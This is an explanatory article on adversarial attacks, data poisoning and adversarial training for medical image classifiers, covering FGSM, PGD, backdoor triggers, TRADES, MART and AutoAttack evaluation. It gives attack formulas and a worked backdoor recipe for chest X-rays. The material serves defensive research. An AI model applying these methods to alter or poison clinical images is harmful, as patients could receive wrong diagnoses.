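# Adversarial training with attacked and poisoned images in medical imaging: how it works and how much robustness it gains

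## Attacked and poisoned medical images

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image to increase the model's current error as much as possible, and the model then trains on the altered image with its correct label. Researchers developed the method on everyday photographs and later applied it to X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and retinal images. Software that analyses these medical images is now used in diagnosis, where an error can harm a patient. How much the method helps depends on who alters the image, when, and by how much.

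### What the models put out

A medical image classifier returns a score for each possible diagnosis. The scores usually add up to 1, and developers read them as probabilities. A network that screens photographs of the retina might return 0.93 for "diabetic retinopathy" and 0.07 for "healthy", and the diagnosis with the higher score is chosen. Chest X-ray classifiers often score each disease separately, since one patient can have several. A segmentation model outlines a region, such as a tumour, lung or polyp. It returns a value for every pixel, and a threshold turns those values into a mask with ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere.

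Training uses a loss function, a formula that compares the model's output with a medical expert's answer and returns a number that is larger when the output is worse. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. For an eye with retinopathy, the loss is 0.07 if the model assigns retinopathy a probability of 0.93, and 2.66 if it assigns 0.07. For segmentation, developers often add a term based on the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Budathoki and Dhakal, 2025) uses a weighted sum of the two losses for training, with a weight of 1.5 on the Dice term and 1 on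 cross-entropy.

The training algorithm computes the gradient of this loss, which gives, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels, and change the pixels so that the loss rises.

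### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the change, which holds one number per pixel value. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

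The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of that change. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm, also common, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest of the image stays nearly the same.

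An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by at most 8 grey levels, about 3% of the full range. A pixel at 120 can move to any value from 112 to 128. In a colour image, the limit applies to red, green and blue separately. Some papers write the budget as a decimal, such as 0.03, which is very nearly 8/255. CT and MRI scanners record far more than 256 levels, so for their images 8/255 means about 3% of the intensity range the developers kept when they rescaled the scan.

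The budget is a stand-in for "too small to notice", but it doesn't measure what a doctor can see. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that attacks on radiology software may be imperceptible to radiologists. But Budathoki and Dhakal tested budgets up to 0.5, at which the alterations are plainly visible.

The cheapest way to find a harmful δ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

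x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. For a small change to the image, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, so the attack needs only the sign. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a different diagnosis.

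The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from where it started, so stronger attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

The step size is α, and "clip" pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of these two attacks on an undefended model. They trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, to tell two classes apart using 960 of the 1,200 retinal photographs in the public Messidor collection. The network classified 71.3% of unaltered test images correctly. FGSM at ε = 2/255, which changes each pixel by at most two grey levels, reduced accuracy to 38.8%. PGD at the same ε, with 20 steps of 1/255 each, reduced it to 8.8%.

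Accuracy under PGD was below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so the attack pushed most of the photographs into the wrong class rather than only making them harder to classify. The baseline is weak, though. A screening tool that is right 71% of the time on unaltered images would be of little use in a clinic, so the experiment is more informative about the mechanism than about any product on sale.

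Researchers have not settled why models are this fragile, but Dong and colleagues describe two influential explanations. Ian Goodfellow and co-workers attributed the fragility to the nearly linear way networks combine their inputs, which is the basis of FGSM. Andrew Ilyas and co-workers argued that models learn patterns that predict the label but can be flipped by a tiny change to the image, so the weakness comes from the training images as much as from the network. If Ilyas is right, a model has to give up some useful patterns to become robust, so adversarial training could reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

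### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradient, and computing it requires full knowledge of the model, called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Square Attack, a well-known black-box method, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that make the output worse. In a transfer attack, the attacker does not need to query the target model. He creates adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target.

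Dong and colleagues tested all of these attacks on the same undefended ResNet-18. For the transfer attack, they computed the PGD perturbations on a different network, MobileNetV2. The ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 71.3% on unaltered images. Its accuracies under attack are given below, in per cent.

| Attack | Access | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | 47.1 | 38.8 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
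| PGD | white-box | 21.3 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack | black-box | 13.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD from MobileNetV2 | transfer | 47.5 | 36.7 | 27.9 | 10.4 |

Keeping the weights secret did not protect this model from an attacker who could query it, although the black-box attack took much longer than PGD (548 seconds versus 23 on Messidor). Transfer attacks did less damage than PGD with full access at every budget. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the usual weakness of transfer attacks to differences in architecture and training data between the substitute and target models. Its method tries to overcome this by disturbing the image features that matter most to the substitute's decision, and it confines the changes to the lesion.

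In the table, Square Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD despite using less information about the model, so 20 steps of PGD had not found the worst image within the budget. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, lowered accuracy at 2/255 further, to 3.8%. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images altered by a stated attack at a stated budget, while clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attacker. The gap between measured accuracy and this worst case hardly matters for an undefended model, but it can be large for a defended one, because some defences merely hide the gradient that PGD follows. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a typical symptom is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one by a wide margin.

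An unseen attack uses an algorithm, budget, norm or type of alteration that training did not include. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that is not caused by an attacker but by something like a new scanner or a different contrast setting.

### Poisoning the training data

The attacks described so far happen at test time, after training. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that the resulting model fails or misbehaves. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, stresses that the damage is then stored in the model's weights. The attacker doesn't need to alter later patients' images, and the model's errors look like ordinary errors.

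Poisoners can have different aims. The crudest is to lower the model's accuracy, either for everyone or for one group of patients, for instance by attaching wrong labels to training images. Abtahi describes a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million.

A second aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a trigger pattern appears in the image. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted one using chest X-rays. A bright square of 3 by 3 pixels was added near the corner of 1% of the training images, about 47 of 4,708, and their labels were changed to a target class. With the square added, the poisoned model assigned 98.9% of test images from the other class to the target class,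 compared with 2.9% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. With 10% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy fell to 75.6% on average and varied a lot between runs, which would be easier to notice. The results may differ for full-size radiographs, since these images measured only 28 by 28 pixels and the square covered about 1% of each.

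The third aim is to make the data unlearnable, and the "attacker" may well be the data's owner. A hospital could add faint noise to the images it publishes so that nobody can train a useful model on them without permission. One common method chooses noise that lowers the training loss. The model learns an easy link between noise and label, so it learns little from the anatomy and does badly on clean images.

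The number of poisoned samples a real attack would need is uncertain. Abtahi concludes from a review of 41 security studies that 100 to 500 can be enough, whatever the size of the training set. For the claim about training-set size, he cites work that he also lists among studies of language models, so applying the claim to scans is partly an extrapolation.

Attacked images are those that someone has altered to fool a model, and poisoned images are training images that someone has altered to corrupt the model or spoil the data. Medical papers do not always distinguish between the two. Budathoki and Dhakal altered only the images they gave to a finished model, yet they close by hoping for models robust to "such data poisoning methods". The difference matters for defence. Adversarial training also puts attacked images into the training set, but the defender makes them and keeps their correct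 labels. Whether it also helps against images poisoned by an outsider is a separate question.

### Who could alter a medical image

In most hospitals, the scanner saves each scan as a DICOM file and sends it to a central archive called the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Doctors and diagnostic software then retrieve it from there. A test-time attacker must either change the file somewhere along that route or be the person who submits it. Dong and colleagues consider money the most likely motive. For example, a clinic might alter an image so that an insurer's software approves a false claim. They also consider black-box and transfer attacks closer to clinical practice than white-box attacks, because an outsider rarely has the model's weights.

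Poisoning requires less access. In Abtahi's threat model, the attacker is an insider whose ordinary job includes adding to the data, such as a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator. This person neither has nor needs access to the model's code or the training computers.

Anyone who can write to the archive can also add fake or corrupted images, a cruder attack than changing pixels by two grey levels. *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an experiment with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them made entirely by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished real from fake with 75% accuracy. At a 2026 radiology congress, MedicalExpo reported, Renato Cuocolo described a hypothetical attack in which blackmailers slip a few corrupted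 images into a hospital's archive and demand money to reveal which images it can trust.

Cuocolo was describing a possible future, and there is very little evidence of such attacks outside experiments. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) says cyberattacks on health care have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are especially exposed, but a break-in or a ransom demand is not an adversarial example. Dell's *Guarding against adversarial machine learning*, an undated company article, says there was no known documented case in medical imaging, and Abtahi labels his own poisoning scenarios "not documented incidents".

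The one claim to the contrary, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), describes a six-week attack on chest X-ray software at a hospital trust in the east of England that changed some 340 to 400 images by at most 4/255. The report is hard to believe as it stands because it is unsigned, names neither the trust nor the software's maker, and cites no public document. Unless the trust or a regulator confirms the attack, the case for defending medical models rests on what attackers could do and on laboratory results like those on Messidor.

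## How a classifier is trained on attacked images

Adversarial training turns an attack such as PGD on the model's own training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem, and most later methods start from it, including the medical ones:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for all the model's weights, and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. The developer's problem is the outer minimum, which is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. Ordinary training lowers the loss only at x itself, so it doesn't limit the loss on an image one grey level away.

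Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many peaks inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high, so a single run of PGD seemed to find a change about as harmful as any gradient-following attack could. They could not rule out rare, much higher peaks. A model's low loss against the PGD attack used in training therefore does not prove that the model is robust.

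### One training step

Training repeats the following steps many thousands of times.

1. Take a batch of images, perhaps 32 or 128, with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for a set number of steps, clipping every pixel to the budget after each one.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
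5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Suppose ε is 8/255, the step size α is 2/255, and a pixel with an original value of 120 starts at 125. The first step moves it to 127. If the gradient still points upwards, the second step moves it to 129, and clipping brings it back to 128.

The worst δ changes when the weights change, but step 4 treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this if δ is the exact worst case and the loss is smooth. Under those conditions, a weight change that lowers the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds, since PGD only approximates the worst case and common networks have kinks in their loss. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

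### Settings and computing cost

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The steps add up to 14 grey levels, so most pixels can reach the edge of the budget from any starting point. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) used ten steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031, nearly the same budget.

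Medical researchers have kept this procedure but often set a smaller limit, ε, on how much the attack can change the image. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used ten attack steps and ε = 4/255 on five collections of medical images, each resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, used seven steps in training and 20 in testing, with ε = 2 for chest X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for lung ultrasound.

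These last budgets are much larger numbers than 4/255, probably because they are on a different scale. The paper's formula doesn't specify the norm, but the paper mentions ℓ2 as the common choice. If ℓ2 applies and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 spread evenly over a greyscale X-ray of 225 by 225 pixels changes each pixel by about 2.3 grey levels. A budget of 0.15 spread evenly over a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels changes each by about 0.04 of a grey level. For the X-rays and ultrasound, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues picked the ε at which the undefended model's accuracy began to fall, but an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis would have no reason to stop at that value.

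Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Seven steps plus the weight update therefore take roughly eight times as much computing as ordinary training, and ten steps take roughly eleven times as much. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold, but also cited two new algorithms that could remove nearly all of it. At elevenfold, a one-day training run takes eleven days, though the finished model is no slower to use.

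Robust training may also need a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small digit-recognition network on PGD images, it gave the same answer for every image, although the same network learned the task well from unaltered digits.

### A linear example

We can work out by hand what this training does to the weights of a simple model. The model multiplies each pixel value in the image x by its weight in w, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score s = w·x + b. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2.0 gives 0.88.

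A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Let the average absolute weight be 0.002 and the budget 8/255. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 8 grey levels and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The score falls by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 50,176 × 0.002 ≈ 3.15

A patient's score falls from 2.0 to about −1.15, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.24. On average, each pixel contributes only about 0.00006 to the fall in score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

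For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst case, so the inner maximum has a formula. Let y be +1 for disease and −1 for healthy. The margin m = y·s is then positive when the model is right, and the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Under the worst attack, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(m − ε·Σ|wᵢ|))

The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the patient above, the ordinary loss is 0.13 and the worst-case loss is 1.42. Training can lower the worst-case loss by widening the margin or shrinking the weights, and it favours weights that add a lot of margin for their size.

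Suppose a second model reaches the same score of 2.0 using only 500 pixels inside a lesion, each with a weight of 0.02. Its absolute weights sum to 10 instead of 100, so the same attack lowers its score by 0.31, and the probability of disease is still 0.84 after the attack. The first model depends on faint cues scattered over the whole image, and adversarial training makes it more like the second.

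Faint cues lose their value because an attacker can reverse them. If a pixel is on average 10 grey levels brighter in patients with the disease, ordinary training will use that difference. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can darken it in images of sick patients and brighten it in images of healthy ones, which turns the difference from +10 into −6. The same attack would only reduce a difference of 60 grey levels to 44.

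The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss to keep weights small. In adversarial training, however, the sum is inside the logarithm, so it has less effect once the model classifies an image by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

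Others disputed both the comparison and the linear explanation behind it. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reported that strong weight decay on its own gave Goodfellow's linear classifier, which told threes from sevens, considerable protection against FGSM. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reported a similar benefit in a small network but cautioned that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. The networks that classify scans are deep and far from linear, so weight decay is unlikely to replace adversarial training for them. The linear example illustrates the mechanism, but it can't be used to predict how robust a real network will be.

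### Why random noise is a weak substitute

It would be much cheaper to add random noise to the training images than to attack them. In the linear example, give every pixel independent noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the attacker's change. Some of the noise raises the score, some lowers it, and nearly all of it cancels. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the standard deviation of the score is

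ε · √(Σwᵢ²) = (8/255) × 0.002 × √50,176 ≈ 0.014

The attack moved the score by 3.15, 224 times as much as the noise did. The noise has an even weaker effect on training, because averaged over many draws it raises the patient's loss by about 0.00001, while the attack raises it by 1.30. Training on noisy images therefore does almost nothing to reduce the model's reliance on scattered cues.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise, using MNIST digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. The error was 86.2% after training with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between those limits. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

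The difference is larger under PGD. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that rewards a model for giving the same output on an image and a noisy copy of it. The trained model classified 94.64% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. A model trained on PGD images with Mądry's method classified 87.30% correctly without the attack and 47.04% under it.

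*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (Li and Liu, 2023) reported better results with noise. Li and Liu used 1,547 microscope images of breast tumours from the public BreakHis collection, 644 benign and 903 malignant. They took a DenseNet-121 network that others had trained on chest X-rays and trained it further on 1,237 of these images. For the defended version, they added Gaussian noise to the training images and changed nothing else. The model trained without noise classified 98.72% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the model trained with noise classified 98.08% correctly.

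They then attacked the 91 malignant test images with FGSM. The original model's accuracy on them fell from 98.90% to 10.99%, and the noise-trained model's fell from 96.70% to 27.47%. Noise training therefore raised the number of cancers recognised under attack from 10 to 25, but the model still missed the other 66.

Li and Liu call this "a certain defensive capability", which is fair, but they report neither ε nor the strength of the noise, so the result is hard to compare with others. In the linear example, the extra loss from noise grows with the square of its standard deviation, so strong noise might account for part of the gain. They also used a single-step attack, while the network that scored 0.15% on CIFAR-10 was attacked with 20 steps. It is unknown how many of the 25 cancers their classifier would still have classified correctly under a 20-step attack.

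### Mixing, TRADES and MART

Mądry's objective uses only attacked images. The main variants also give the unaltered image a role, usually to protect clean accuracy.

The simplest is a weighted average of the two losses, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

c · L(f(x), y) + (1 − c) · L(f(x + δ), y)

They set c to 0.5 and did not try other values. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues include a version of this in their comparison, and also their own method, RTDA, which adds everyday image distortions to the attacked images.

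Zhang and colleagues derived their method, TRADES, from a way of counting errors. An attacked image can end up in the wrong class because the model already misclassified the original, or because the original was right but lay so close to the decision boundary that a change within ε carried it across. The total error under attack is the sum of the two, and TRADES gives each its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

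The loss L on the unaltered image keeps the diagnosis accurate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities after the attack are from those before it, and is zero when they agree. Lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. In the linear example, the attack moved the probability of disease from 0.88 to 0.24, a divergence of 0.92. With β = 5, this adds 4.6 to an ordinary loss of 0.13, so training would focus almost entirely on reducing the divergence.

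The KL term doesn't contain the label y, so the TRADES attack changes the image to move the model's output away from its output on the original image, rather than away from the correct label. Zhang and colleagues note that unlabelled images can contribute to this term. That could suit hospitals, where scans often accumulate faster than experts can label them. The attack must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

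The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to attack. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. As β approaches zero, training produces a classifier that is always right on unaltered points and always wrong under attack. As β grows without limit, training produces a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, so attacks cannot change its answer, but it is wrong half the time.

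A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. Without an effective defence, robust accuracy at this ε is close to zero, as it was for the noise-trained network. Accuracies are in per cent.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

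Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β, probably because digits are easier to tell apart. Developers of a medical model therefore can't copy a value of β from another task and expect the same trade-off. TRADES remains in use, and Mouton and colleagues trained their medical classifiers with it in 2026, at β = 5.

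MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, came from an experiment on which training images matter most. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255. They selected the 13% of training images that the network misclassified even without an attack, and an equally large set that it classified correctly. Then they retrained the network, leaving one of these sets unaltered and attacking all the other images. Robustness dropped sharply when the misclassified images were left unaltered, but only slightly when the correctly classified set was.

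MART accordingly puts more weight on images the model finds hard. Write p(x) for the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and q(x) for the highest probability it assigns to any wrong class. The loss is

−log p(x + δ) − log(1 − q(x + δ)) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) · (1 − p(x))

The factor 1 − p(x) is 0.12 for an image whose correct class the model gives a probability of 0.88, and 0.76 for one whose correct class it gives 0.24. The harder image therefore counts about six times as much in the KL term. The term with q penalises the model for giving a high probability to any single wrong class under attack. It adds something new only when there are three or more diagnoses, because with two, 1 − q equals p and the term just doubles the cross-entropy.

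### Attacked images made once

All of these methods need a lot of computation because they compute new attacks at every training step. It takes less computation to attack a finished model once, save the altered images, and retrain on them together with the originals.

Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, describe this procedure for a ResNet-50 that separates CT images of COVID-19 patients from other CT images. They "merely discuss" it as a strategy and report no test of the retrained model. Their attack would also have produced poor training images. The undefended model correctly classified 32 of 40 test images without COVID-19, and it still classified 32 correctly after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.1. At 0.3, where they could already see the alteration, it classified 30 correctly, and accuracy didn't reach zero until 0.9.

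Even with a stronger attack, a fixed set of attacked images would protect less, because the images target weaknesses of the original model, which changes during retraining. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy was still 86.0% on images made by running seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 on an undefended copy of the network, but it fell to 50.0% when they ran the same attack on the trained network itself. Further training on saved images from the undefended copy would have added almost no protection, although the network still failed on half of the photographs under a fresh attack.

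A classifier can also memorise a fixed set of attacked images more easily. Li and Liu had 596 CT images for training. Attacking each image once gives 596 altered images, while attacking each one again in every one of 100 passes gives 59,600.

Florian Tramèr and co-workers had tried a more careful version on everyday photographs, training a network on attacks computed against several other networks so that it would resist transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that this does not work against white-box attackers, because PGD reliably finds new adversarial examples for such a network. A hospital that worries only about an outsider with a substitute model might accept this limit, but good results on saved images do not show that a network is robust in general.

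### Two ways the training fails

Even with fresh attacks, a network can learn to resist them on the training images without becoming robust on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers, whose model reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images but did much worse on attacked test images. Typically, accuracy on new attacked images peaks partway through training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling.

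Wang and colleagues note that robust training tends to need more data than ordinary training. Dong and colleagues warn that the small, unbalanced datasets common in medicine make overfitting worse.

The usual remedy is to set some images aside, attack them at intervals during training, and keep the version of the model that does best on them. Unaltered images are unsuitable for this. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that the error on unaltered validation images had levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop. Mouton and colleagues did the same in 2026. The choice is noisy when there is little data. The breast-tumour study had 154 validation images, so a single image would shift the measured accuracy by 0.65 percentage points.

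The other failure comes from replacing PGD with FGSM to save computing time. FGSM needs only one attack step, so training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. At large ε, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images. For given weights, FGSM produces only one altered version of each image, always at the edge of the budget. The network can learn to handle that version, or even to recognise the correct label from the pattern of the alteration, since the attack uses the label to compute it. The loss elsewhere within the budget stays high. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image no longer points towards the harmful changes.

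According to Mądry and colleagues, the loss at small ε is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images, and one-step training can work. This may reassure medical researchers who use budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, but they should still test the trained model with PGD.

Testing with FGSM alone will not reveal the collapse, because the network has learned to resist exactly that attack. Mądry and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Uri Shaham and co-workers, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against a competent attacker. Running PGD on a few batches during training takes little compute and will reveal a collapse, because accuracy under FGSM stays high while accuracy under PGD drops towards zero.

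## How much robustness classifiers gain

Researchers measure the gain from adversarial training by running the same attack on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, then comparing their accuracies. The result depends heavily on the attack, since a weak attack makes the trained network look more robust than it is.

### AutoAttack

A tester who uses PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can inflate robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes their description of it as "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent". RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for robustness.

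As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- Targeted Auto-PGD tries to push the image into one chosen wrong class after another, using a different loss.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the decision boundary, and succeeds if that change fits within ε.
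- Square Attack adds a black-box method.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four.

The second attack needs its own loss because cross-entropy can leave PGD without a gradient. Suppose a network's raw scores for two diagnoses, called logits, differ by 2, which gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.88. If the developer multiplies all logits by 100, every diagnosis stays the same, but the difference becomes 200 and the probability of the wrong diagnosis drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary single-precision software rounds this to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD changes no pixels and the network looks perfectly robust. An attacker could undo the scaling by dividing the logits by 100.

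Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the ratio, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. Many medical classifiers have only two classes, so testers must drop or replace this part of AutoAttack, which makes the test somewhat weaker.

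AutoAttack is also slow. On the Messidor retinal photographs, it took Dong and colleagues 739 seconds, more than 30 times as long as PGD.

### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

The network with the multiplied logits is an extreme case of gradient masking. Testers check for masking by looking for results that would be impossible if every attack found the worst image within its budget. Examples are a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, a one-step attack that does more damage than a many-step one, and a larger budget that leaves accuracy higher than a smaller one does.

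PGD can overestimate robustness even after ordinary training. Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 for two classes of skin lesion scored 12.5% under PGD at ε = 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255, but Square Attack reduced the score at 8/255 to 2.9%. PGD's search had evidently stalled, and testing with PGD alone would have overestimated robustness at 8/255 by about ten percentage points.

AutoAttack is limited because it uses the same attacks against every defence. Some defences add random noise to each image or compress it before the network classifies it, which can make the gradient unreliable. An adapted attack takes the whole defence into account, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws or by computing it with a smooth approximation of the compression step. *Reducing information dependency* follows a checklist for testing defences that Nicholas Carlini and co-workers published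 in 2019. The checklist includes adapted attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and a check that the attacks have converged, meaning that further steps no longer lower accuracy.

Adversarial training changes only the network's weights and adds no component at test time, so a white-box gradient attack on the network targets the whole defence. This makes results for adversarial training easier to trust than results for most other defences.

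### Why figures from different studies don't compare

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, ε, at which it was measured. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to grade diabetic retinopathy using images perturbed with PGD. On the same photographs, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.8% at ε = 1/255 and 28.3% at ε = 8/255.

Converting between norms doesn't solve the problem, because the conversion depends on image size. Changing every value in a colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 12.2 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, but only 1.7 for a 32 by 32 one. Size also matters under the ℓ∞ norm, because in a linear model the effect of an attack adds up over all the pixels, and a 224 by 224 greyscale image has 49 times as many as a 32 by 32 one. Shrinking an image also averages away faint patterns that a model might learn to depend on. In 2026, Mouton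 and colleagues reported balanced accuracies of 57% to 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for undefended models, but they used 32 by 32 images, so the results are a poor guide to full-size scans.

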